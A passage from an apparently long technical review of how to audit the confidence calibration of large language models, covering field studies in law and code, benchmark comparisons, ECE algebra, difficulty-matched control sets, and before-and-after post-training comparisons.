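The red herring lowered accuracy most on problems that the model had rated easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest group and 6.1 points in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy can't fall on a problem that a model never solves even without the red herring, and such cases are three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. As a share of the correct answers, the losses were closer, at 26% in the easiest group and 16% in the hardest. When Akimitsu dropped the cases that a model solved less than half the time, the trend across ratings halved and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

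The title's claim that models are "more confident" has weaker support than the loss of accuracy. Models rated the versions with a red herring as 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). Difficulty ratings also don't measure confidence, because a model can rate a problem as easy and still give its answer a low probability of being correct. Without probabilities, the answers can't be binned by confidence and ECE can't be calculated.

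Models gave the same final answer across the five runs about as consistently with the red herring as without it. The five models with no reasoning mode were slightly more consistent when it was present. An auditor who measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers would therefore have recorded almost no change in average confidence while accuracy fell by 12 points. Akimitsu ran the models with random sampling switched off, so agreement was higher than an auditor would normally see.

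### Law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer products on 60 cases in Indian contract law: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, the search assistant Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Each had to give a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence from 1 to 10. The cases used anonymised facts from known judgments. Ten concerned a 2018 amendment that required courts to enforce contracts in many situations where they previously had discretion.

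| Product | Right, of 60 | Mean confidence | Wrong | Wrong with confidence 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

Mean confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Meta AI was more confident than Perplexity but got five fewer cases right. All of Meta AI's errors came with a confidence of 9 or 10, so a lawyer would have had no low score to warn them of any error. In one case, Perplexity invented a seven-day period to fix a breach, where the statute requires 30 days' written notice.

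John and colleagues report the errors as a share of all 60 cases (31.7% for Meta AI). They don't report how many answers had a confidence rating of 9 or 10, so we can't calculate the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong, which an audit needs. They rightly say that their measure is not an estimate of calibration.

The researchers attribute many errors to the weight of older judgments in the training data. The three products did worst on the ten cases about the amendment, getting 7, 6 and 5 right. But each got only one more right on the ten cases about damages, so this is weak evidence that recent law is a special problem. The prompt may also have raised confidence. It told the models to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, even though the researchers considered it unsettled whether the amendment applies to older contracts.

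### Programming

Programs are easier to audit because tests can grade them. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 short Python programs for 100 tasks that invite security flaws. In separate calls, each model stated the probability that its program worked and the probability that it was secure. The researchers then ran each program against ordinary tests and simulated attacks.

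All three models were often overconfident, and they were worse at judging whether a program worked than whether it was secure. The security figures are flawed because the prompt told the model to assume that the program worked, but the researchers counted a program as secure only if it also passed the ordinary tests. A model could correctly judge that a program would be secure if it worked and still be marked wrong because the program didn't work. This flaw makes the models look more overconfident about security than they were, so it cannot explain why they did worse at judging whether programs worked. Calibration was even worse on tasks set in large, multi-file projects, which are closer to real work.

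Newer models are also overconfident when they work as agents, taking many steps to fix a fault in an existing project. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports true success rates of 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three models overestimated their success before starting, after finishing, and when asked to review the result critically. Their overconfidence therefore extended to judgments of finished work, whereas in the geometric analysis study it may have been confined to forecasts.

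Token probabilities are hardly more useful for code. According to *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), the average probability per token was typically above 0.90 both for programs that passed their tests and for programs that failed. On one standard benchmark, the two averages differed by only 0.007 to 0.012. The average is a poor estimate of the probability that a program works because most tokens are almost fully determined by the ones before them, and a single wrong token can break the program.

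### Broad question sets

Broad question sets cover more models than the field audits do. The largest comparison of stated confidence that gives full figures is *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Fifty questions each covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. In three separate runs, the models gave each question an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

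The table shows six of the models and the volunteer. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the Brier score each would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
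| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score. Gemini got more questions right, but Opus's confidence improved more on a constant guess (by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini). Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so not all recent models are overconfident. Newer models are not always better calibrated either, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of the 15, behind both older Gemini 2.5 models.

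ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with 25% confidence. That comparison is too harsh, because random guesses are mostly wrong and therefore easy to predict. A model that is right 67% of the time and always says so scores 0.22. Measured against a constant guess of its own accuracy, only Flash-Lite is clearly worse.

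With 200 questions per run, the best models' ECE values are not far above what chance alone can produce, so their order means little. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the scoring rule treats each one as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Only the calculation questions resemble a technical field, and nearly all the models did well on those.

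Choi and colleagues tested newer models on far more questions. They collected stated confidence on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, using a prompt that allowed a justification of at most 30 words. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated and got 87.3% right, counting only the 7,561 questions for which it gave a valid answer. GPT-5.5 got 80.5% right, Qwen3.5-35B 63.5% and GPT-5.4 nano 40.8%. More confident answers were generally more accurate, but several models were strongly overconfident.

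All eight models tested were overconfident on 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. Sonnet 5 was again the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.108 and a mean confidence 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy. In the worst case, the difference was 59.6 points. The tight limit on written reasoning probably lowered accuracy on both sets, so these figures may not match what users see when a model can reason at greater length.

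### What recurs, and why the ECE values cannot be ranked

Models were overconfident in nearly every audit, and their confidence stayed high even where their accuracy dropped sharply. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also found overconfidence on long-form science questions, where stated confidences clustered near the top of the scale and did not correlate with accuracy. In other audits, confidence was often better for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right than for predicting how many would be right. The medical, legal and economics audits tested only post-trained models, so they cannot show whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

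ECE depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so the higher ECE in geometric analysis (0.513, against 0.386 in medicine) does not show that models are worse calibrated there. A model that always states 0.90 has an ECE of 0.05 on questions it gets right 85% of the time and 0.80 on questions it gets right 10% of the time. Models also tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, as *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found. In geometric analysis, the model solved only 9 of 87 problems and every forecast had to be at least 0.50, so its ECE had to be at least about 0.40. *A-ProS* (2026), a study of competitive programming, likewise attributes its ECE values of more than 0.35 to low success rates and a five-point confidence scale, and uses them only to compare models.

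A model's ECE can differ greatly between question sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.086 on ConfidenceBench but 0.391 on *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from many cultures. Both measurements used stated confidence and ten equal-width bins. On MSQA, GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.341 counted as reasonable calibration. ECE can also vary widely within one field. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested one model on several question sets, mostly related to biology, and found ECEs from 0.033 to 0.193.

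Differences in how audits measure confidence also make their results hard to compare. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recorded both stated confidence and token probability for the same answers to MMLU-Pro questions, from models that got only 16% to 29% right. Mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean token probability. The medical audit used token probabilities and the geometric analysis study used stated forecasts, so a difference of 0.13 between their ECE values could come from the method alone.

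## Comparing a technical field with a matched control set

In the invented audit, the post-trained model's mean confidence on structural engineering questions was 0.236 above its accuracy. The model may be especially overconfident in structural engineering, or the questions may have been hard and it would be just as overconfident on equally hard questions about anything else. A control set from outside the field can help distinguish these explanations, but an easy control set will make any hard field look like a special weakness.

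### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, reports the same pattern in 11 models. Across all the question sets, the models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%, but results varied widely. GPT-4o stated 92% confidence on science trivia and got 97% right. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, it stated 86% and got 36% right. Its accuracy was 61 points lower on the puzzles, while its confidence was only 6 points lower. An auditor who used the trivia as a control set would attribute this overconfidence to the subject, when it may come from the puzzles' difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the same puzzles right with 98% confidence, so the subject doesn't make every model overconfident.

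Trivia and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, whose questions differ in difficulty but in little else. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability, so the grading doesn't depend on luck. With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with a mean confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%.

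The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope of about 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had the steepest, at almost exactly 1. Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. A language model used to check the replies found strong signs of this in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose slope was also low, at 0.18. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the confidence of newer ones may track difficulty better.

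The simplest explanation for the effect is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of the chance of being right, so it changes less than accuracy when questions get easier or harder, whatever their subject. Suppose a model's mean confidence on any set of questions is halfway between its accuracy on that set and its usual accuracy of 80%. On an easy set, where its accuracy is 96%, its mean confidence is 88%, so it is underconfident by 8 percentage points. On a hard set, where its accuracy is 40%, its mean confidence is 60%, so it is overconfident by 20 points.

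A model that is calibrated overall can still show the effect when someone else sorts the questions. For example, the model that gave 0.80 to every answer was overconfident in engineering and underconfident in history. So if experts fill a domain slice with questions they know are tricky, overconfidence on that slice is weak evidence of how well the model is calibrated in the field as a whole.

### How accuracy alone changes the score

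Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence, q, and gets a smaller share of them right, a. All its answers fall into one bin, so

ECE = |a − q| = q − a.

If q is 0.90 and the model gets 63% of the field questions and 83% of the control questions right, its ECE is 0.27 in the field and 0.07 on the control set. The model treated both sets in exactly the same way. The Brier score has the same problem. It is

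a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q),

which gives 0.306 in the field and 0.146 on the control set.

Real models can come close to this simple case. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its answer and confidence on multiple-choice questions in three sciences at three levels. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy and ECE add up to its mean confidence. The table gives this sum for the seven sets on which GPT-4o got less than 80% right.

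| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school chemistry | 0.790 | 0.125 | 0.915 |
| High school physics | 0.720 | 0.206 | 0.926 |
| Expert biology | 0.686 | 0.201 | 0.887 |
| College physics | 0.670 | 0.253 | 0.923 |
| College chemistry | 0.590 | 0.311 | 0.901 |
| Expert physics | 0.433 | 0.434 | 0.867 |
| Expert chemistry | 0.350 | 0.485 | 0.835 |

Most of the variation in ECE comes from accuracy, because accuracy varies by 44 percentage points and the sum by only 9. At high school level, GPT-4o had a much lower ECE in biology (0.029) than in physics (0.206), but it also got 95% of the biology questions right and only 72% of the physics questions. On expert biology, where its accuracy was close to that on high school physics, its ECE was 0.201, almost the same as in high school physics.

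Confidence is usually higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so the algebra needs a second version. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, write μ₁ for the mean confidence on right answers and μ₀ for the mean confidence on wrong ones. If every bin is overconfident, then

ECE = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

The term in brackets can't be negative, so higher accuracy never raises ECE as long as μ₁ and μ₀ stay the same. With μ₁ = 0.90 and μ₀ = 0.80, ECE is 0.233 when accuracy is 0.63 and 0.053 when accuracy is 0.83.

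Yang and colleagues made this point about two models answering the same questions, but it applies equally to one model answering two sets of questions. They also tested how much accuracy matters in practice by comparing eight pairs of open models on five question sets. Each pair was either a larger and a smaller model from one family or one model with more and less reasoning. The correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67, with a 95% interval of −0.81 to −0.45.

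A well-calibrated model would lower its confidence on a harder set, and one whose confidence stays at 0.90 while its accuracy drops to 63% is badly calibrated there. But it may adjust just as poorly for difficulty in every other field, so the higher ECE doesn't show that the problem is specific to this field.

### Ways to match the questions

Format and topic are the easiest things to match. If the field questions have four options, the control questions should too, so that a blind guess is right 25% of the time in both sets. An auditor could also choose a neighbouring topic, such as machine design as a control for structural engineering. Matching format and topic does not equalise difficulty. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) covers six subjects whose questions all have the form "Name one X that satisfies Y". Llama 3.1 70B was almost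 always right about languages and rivers but much less accurate about regions and awards.

To match on difficulty, the auditor needs a score for each question that does not depend on the audited model. Sun and colleagues estimated their scores by fitting the formula

P(right answer) = σ(θ − b),

where θ is a model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the two are equal. They chose this over a plain failure rate because a failure says more about a question when the model that failed is a strong one. If strong models have answered the field questions and weak ones the control questions, a failure rate of 40% marks a much harder question in the field. When the same models have answered everything, the plain rate is good enough for ranking. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, a study of confidence in African languages,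 found that the two methods ranked questions almost identically. The auditor should therefore have one group of models answer both sets and score all the questions together.

The auditor can also use difficulty scores to match the control set to the field on accuracy. The auditor ranks the control questions by difficulty and adds them to the set, starting with the hardest, until the audited model's accuracy on the set equals its accuracy in the field. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so when the accuracies are equal, any difference in overconfidence equals the difference in mean confidence.

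Instead of selecting questions, the auditor can keep the whole control set and change the weight of each answer. If accuracy is a on the control set and t in the field, the weights are

t / a for a right answer and (1 − t) / (1 − a) for a wrong one.

With a = 0.83 and t = 0.63, each right answer has a weight of 0.76 and each wrong answer a weight of 2.18. The weighted accuracy is then 0.63, and the auditor calculates ECE or the Brier score with the same weights.

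When two models answer the same questions, the auditor can also keep only those that both got right or both got wrong. This works for comparing a base model with its post-trained version, but not for matching a field with a control set, because their questions differ. In the invented audit of 200 questions, both versions were right on 110, both were wrong on 60, and only one was right on the remaining 30. On the 170 questions kept, any change in overconfidence must come from confidence alone. Higher confidence is better on the 110 questions both got right and worse on the 60 both got wrong.

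### What changes when accuracy is held equal

Yang and colleagues combine three comparisons in a framework called ACE, for accuracy-controlled evaluation. The first reweights answers by outcome. The second keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In the third, both models rate a shared pool of their answers. An example with Qwen2.5 7B and 72B shows how far the results can diverge. It uses stated confidence on 1,500 trivia questions, of which the 7B model got 41.4% right and the 72B model 71.7%.

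| Comparison | ECE, 7B | ECE, 72B | Better calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model on all its own answers | 0.328 | 0.206 | 72B |
| 72B reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 | 7B |
| Only questions with the same outcome | 0.270 | 0.276 | about equal |
| Both models rate the same answers | 0.284 | 0.186 | 72B |

The large model's calibration advantage becomes a disadvantage after reweighting, but reweighting may penalize it too heavily. It doubles the influence of the questions the large model still gets wrong, which are probably among the most misleading in the set. On the 1,003 questions where both models had the same outcome, they were about equally well calibrated. It seems that the large model's lower ECE came mostly from its higher accuracy, but that it was still better at judging answers presented to it.

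Such reversals are common. Yang and colleagues made 720 comparisons of this kind across all methods of measuring confidence, using both ECE and the Brier score. In 265 of them, the model that looked better calibrated on the raw score looked worse after the adjustment. Sampling noise could explain many of these, but 122, about one in six of all comparisons, remained reversals in at least 95% of bootstrap samples. Reversals were much rarer when the two accuracies were within 10 percentage points of each other, so a raw comparison between a field and a control set is least risky when the model's accuracy on the two is similar.

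Reweighting is the recommended default because it uses every answer. But it makes the strong assumption that if accuracy fell, confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers would each stay the same. The results from African languages suggest this assumption is false.

### The clearest test: English and African languages

Grimbly's main set, AfriMMLU, has 500 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, which professionals translated from English into 16 African languages. Seven open models answered them, and Grimbly used the probability of the answer letter as confidence. Accuracy in the African languages was half that in English. Confidence was also much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English. This could be because confidence is a weaker signal of correctness in the African languages, or because the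 questions are harder for the models in those languages and confidence separates answers poorly on any hard question.

Grimbly tested this by changing which English questions served as the control. Each question's difficulty score was the share of 5,226 other models on a public leaderboard that got it wrong.

| English questions used for comparison | Difference in AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | −0.216 |
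| Right answers dropped at random until accuracy matches | almost unchanged |
| All, with more weight on hard questions until accuracy matches | −0.001 |
| Grouped by difficulty and compared within groups | −0.116 to −0.196 |

Dropping right answers at random lowers accuracy but leaves the same kinds of right and wrong answers, so the AUROC hardly changes. Reweighting by outcome, as in ACE, would leave it unchanged for the same reason. Shifting the weight to hard questions can change the AUROC because it changes which questions count. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the AUROC was only 0.54, below the African average of 0.60. The difference almost vanished at equal accuracy because English confidence also separated right from wrong answers poorly on the remaining questions. The confidence of right and wrong answers therefore changes as questions get harder, contrary to the assumption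 behind reweighting by outcome.

To compare the languages at equal difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English, calculated the AUROC for both languages in each group, and averaged the results. Between 54% and 91% of the original difference remained, depending on the difficulty score and the weight given to each group. The remaining difference could come from weaker confidence in the African languages or from harder questions, since a question that is easy in English can be hard in Wolof. Even in the four easiest groups, accuracy was 46 to 56 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English. The difference in AUROC was large where the difference in accuracy was large, and close to zero where accuracy was equal. Grimbly therefore concludes that the data cannot separate the two explanations, and recommends that researchers publish the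 raw difference alongside an adjusted one.

The same design works for technical fields, with the field in place of the African languages and the control set in place of English. It works better in one respect, because other models can answer the field questions themselves to measure their difficulty. Grimbly had difficulty scores only for the English versions, and they predicted difficulty in the African languages poorly. When the field and control questions are equally difficult, accuracy should also be close to equal, unless the audited model is weaker in that field than the other models' results suggest. Matching the two sets on accuracy would hide such a weakness.

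### The invented audit with a control set

Suppose the auditor gives the post-trained model 400 control questions in the same format from other branches of engineering. The model gets 83% right with a mean confidence of 0.89, so it is overconfident by 0.06. In structural engineering it was overconfident by 0.236, which is 0.176 more. This looks like a serious problem with the model's calibration in structural engineering.

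The auditor then ranks the control questions by how often other models get them wrong and adds them to the matched set, starting with the hardest. When the set contains 100 questions, the model's accuracy on it matches the field's 63%. Its mean confidence on these questions is 0.85 and its overconfidence is 0.22, which reduces the field's excess overconfidence to 0.016. On the other 300 control questions, the model gets about 90% right with a mean confidence of about 0.90, so nearly all its overconfidence on the full control set comes from the hardest quarter.

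Reweighting by outcome gives a similar answer. Suppose the model's mean confidence is 0.90 on the control questions it gets right and 0.84 on those it gets wrong. At an accuracy of 0.63, its mean confidence would be 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.84 = 0.878, and its overconfidence would be 0.248, slightly more than in the field.

The post-trained model is therefore about as overconfident in structural engineering as on other engineering questions that are equally hard for it. To find out whether post-training did more harm in structural engineering than on the matched questions, the auditor also has to run the base model on the 100 matched questions. The base model gets 62% of them right, with a mean confidence of 0.65.

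| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field (200) | Base | 0.62 | 0.668 | 0.048 |
| Field (200) | Post-trained | 0.63 | 0.866 | 0.236 |
| Matched control (100) | Base | 0.62 | 0.650 | 0.030 |
| Matched control (100) | Post-trained | 0.63 | 0.850 | 0.220 |

Post-training added 0.188 to overconfidence in the field and 0.190 on the matched questions. The field-specific effect is the difference between these changes:

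(0.236 − 0.048) − (0.220 − 0.030) = −0.002.

Post-training made the model much more overconfident about structural engineering, but it did the same on the matched questions, so there is no sign of an effect specific to the field. If overconfidence on the matched questions had risen by only 0.05, the field-specific effect would have been 0.138.

Comparing changes also removes some errors that affect both versions of the model alike. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10% of the field questions and none of the control questions. Both versions then lose about 7 points of measured accuracy in the field and look more overconfident there by about the same amount. These errors cancel when the auditor subtracts one version's results from the other's, but they remain when the auditor compares only the post-trained model's results across the two sets. That model's true accuracy in the field would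 be about 70%, so the auditor would have matched it with control questions that are too hard.

Matching still matters when the auditor compares changes, because confidence cannot rise above 1. On the 300 easier control questions, the post-trained model's mean confidence is about 0.90. If the base model's was 0.85, post-training raised it by only about 0.05. Mean confidence over all 400 control questions would rise by 0.09, less than half the rise of 0.20 in the field. An auditor who skipped the matching could mistake the difference for a field-specific effect.

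### What matching can hide

Matching the control set on accuracy can hide the problem the auditor is looking for. Suppose the model has learned a wrong rule about how beams bend and applies it with great confidence. Its accuracy in the field falls, so the auditor picks harder control questions, on which the model is also often confidently wrong. The field then shows no excess of confident errors, although the model does have a specific problem with beams. In Grimbly's calibration results, for example, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English across all questions, but 0.09 lower than on only the hardest English questions. Anyone who published only the matched figure could misleadingly claim that the models were better calibrated in the African languages.

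Even if the excess is small after matching, an engineer who uses the model will still see a 30% error rate on structural questions where its reported confidence is 0.96. Grimbly's study measures this practical effect for African-language questions. If a model answers the questions it is most confident about first, and must keep its error rate no higher than in English, it can answer only 7.6% of them. Users face the raw difference, which the matched difference helps to explain.

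Selecting control questions that the post-trained model got wrong can also create a false effect by making that model look worse than the base model, as it would with the domain slice. The auditor should therefore rank questions using other models' answers, and use the audited model's accuracy only to decide where to stop. If post-training changed accuracy by different amounts in the two sets, matching them on accuracy after post-training would hide part of the effect of post-training. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the control questions using only difficulty scores, or using the base model's accuracy, and keeping the same questions for both versions.

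Difficulty scores can also mislead, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models overlapped more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical for human forecasters. If most models have learned the same wrong rule about beams, they will fail the questions that depend on it. Those questions will then be scored as very hard, and the auditor will match them with control questions that models also get wrong.

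Grimbly could measure part of this problem by also scoring difficulty from the errors of the other models in the study, mostly from the Qwen family. The models got only 16% right on the tenth of the English questions that this score ranked hardest, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Their AUROC was 0.37, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The questions that the leaderboard score ranked hardest were difficult in a more ordinary way, with 31% right and an AUROC of 0.54. But the leaderboard score was also worse at predicting which questions the audited models would miss, so it may correct too little for difficulty. An auditor can use both scores and treat the two results as a range.

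Choosing hard questions can also change the topic. In Grimbly's English set, the subject "global facts" made up 21% of all questions but 37% of the harder ones. In the invented audit, the 100 hardest control questions might come mostly from fluid mechanics, and the comparison would then be between structural engineering and fluid mechanics. To prevent this, the auditor can select the hardest questions within each subject and keep the subjects in their original proportions.

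### Noise in small matched sets

Matching reduced the control set from 400 questions to 100. The model answered 63 of these correctly, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.53 to 0.72 for its true accuracy on such questions. Its mean confidence was 0.85, so its true overconfidence on them could be from 0.13 to 0.32. The field's measured excess of 0.016 over the control set is therefore compatible with a true excess of 0.10, even if the field's figure contained no error.

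The comparison of changes is just as uncertain. Suppose the two versions of the model differ on 30 of the 200 field questions, as before, and on 15 of the 100 matched ones. Random variation in which answers are right then gives the estimated field-specific effect a margin of error of about ±0.09. So the result of −0.002 rules out a field-specific effect as large as the overall rise of 0.19, but not one of 0.05. Reducing the margin to ±0.03 would take about nine times as many questions, or 1,800 in the field and 900 matched ones. If only a quarter of the control questions are hard enough, the auditor would need to start with 3,600 control questions. When computing a bootstrap interval, the auditor should repeat the matching in every resample, as Grimbly did, because the choice of matched questions is also a source of error.

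A few questions can also determine whether a matched comparison shows an advantage or a disadvantage. When Grimbly used all ten tested models and the difficulty score from the other models in the study, matching on accuracy gave the African languages a slight AUROC advantage of 0.034. Removing 27 of the 479 questions was enough to eliminate that advantage, whereas eliminating the disadvantage at equal difficulty required removing 175.

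Discrimination is especially hard to compare between fields because a good model gives few wrong answers, which makes the estimate imprecise. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 in each of six groups of subjects. A model typically made only about 20 errors in a group, and the 95% interval for its AUROC there was typically 0.20 wide. Cacioli also split the questions into random halves and ranked the six groups by AUROC in each half, separately for each model. The two rankings barely agreed, with a median correlation of 0.16.

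Averages over all 33 models were much more stable. Mean AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects, at 0.750, and lowest for formal reasoning and natural science, at 0.655 and 0.662. The applied subjects ranked first in all 500 bootstrap resamples. The models were least accurate on the applied subjects (83%) and most accurate on the humanities (92%), so difficulty does not explain the ranking in any simple way. Some fields may therefore really differ in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Finding evidence of this required dozens of models, and an audit of one model on 250 questions per field would probably have missed it.

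## The same models before and after post-training

Researchers can use a paired study to test whether post-training caused a model's overconfidence. They give the same questions to a base model and its post-trained version, then report the changes in accuracy, confidence and calibration separately. This needs no control set, because both versions answer the same questions and are graded with the same answer key.

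The base and post-trained versions of a model sometimes choose different answers, so part of a change in confidence may come from the change of answer. This is often a small problem. On 1,200 common-sense questions in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B chose the same option at least 1,104 times. It is harder to find a prompt that is fair to both versions, because text that suits a base model may handicap one trained on conversations.

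Comparing two versions of a model also shows only the combined effect of everything the developer did between them. Papers often call the later version "instruction-tuned", but developers have usually applied preference tuning or reinforcement learning to it as well.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training, both measured on the same subset of the MMLU exam. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

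These values look small partly because both diagrams bin the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one. Each question then contributes four confidences, and exactly one of the four options is right. If the probabilities add up to 1, mean confidence and the share of right options are both 0.25 for any model, so the usual measure of overconfidence is always zero. ECE still detects a problem, but it gives a smaller number than it would for chosen answers alone. Suppose a model always gives its chosen letter a probability q, splits the rest evenly, and is right with frequency a, which is lower than q. The gap for the chosen letter is q − a. Each of the other letters has a confidence of (1 − q)/3 and is right (1 − a)/3 of the time, a gap of (q − a)/3. The average over the four options is

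ECE over all options = [(q − a) + 3 × (q − a)/3] / 4 = (q − a)/2.

In this simple case, GPT-4's 0.074 corresponds to a gap of about 0.15 between confidence and accuracy in its chosen answers, and the base model's 0.007 to a gap of about 0.01.

OpenAI did not disclose how many questions the subset contained or how accurate either version was on it. The model went through RLHF between the two diagrams, but OpenAI withheld the details of the training method and how it built the training data, citing competition and safety.

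OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, which were not the questions used in the reliability diagrams. Average accuracy was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. The model wrote an explanation before each exam answer, which it would not have done when OpenAI recorded the probabilities of the answer letters for the diagrams. The exam scores are still the usual evidence that post-training left GPT-4's knowledge unchanged while harming its calibration.

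The flat average also hides changes in both directions on technical subjects:

| Exam | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AP Physics 2 | 62.2% | 71.1% |
| AP Statistics | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| AP Biology | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Medical self-assessment | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

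The olympiad paper has only 60 questions, so the rise of almost 12 percentage points is seven questions and could be chance. The changes in most of the other rows could also be chance. Post-training greatly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so even for GPT-4, whether accuracy rose depends on the questions.

### Six open models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of six open models on the same MMLU questions and report accuracy and ECE, using the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. They ran each post-trained version twice, once with the base model's plain text prompt and once in the chat format. The difference between the base model and the plain-prompt run comes from training alone, and the difference between the two post-trained runs comes from the format.

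| Model | Accuracy, base | Post-trained, plain | Post-trained, chat | ECE, base | Post-trained, plain | Post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
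| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 3.7 percentage points to accuracy and 13.1 to ECE when both versions received the same prompt. The chat format added another 1.1 points to accuracy and 2.7 to ECE, so it accounts for only about a sixth of the total increase in ECE.

The gain in accuracy strengthens the result, because the models' confidence must have risen even more. The average Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.218 with the plain prompt and 0.232 in the chat format, even though a gain in accuracy should improve it.

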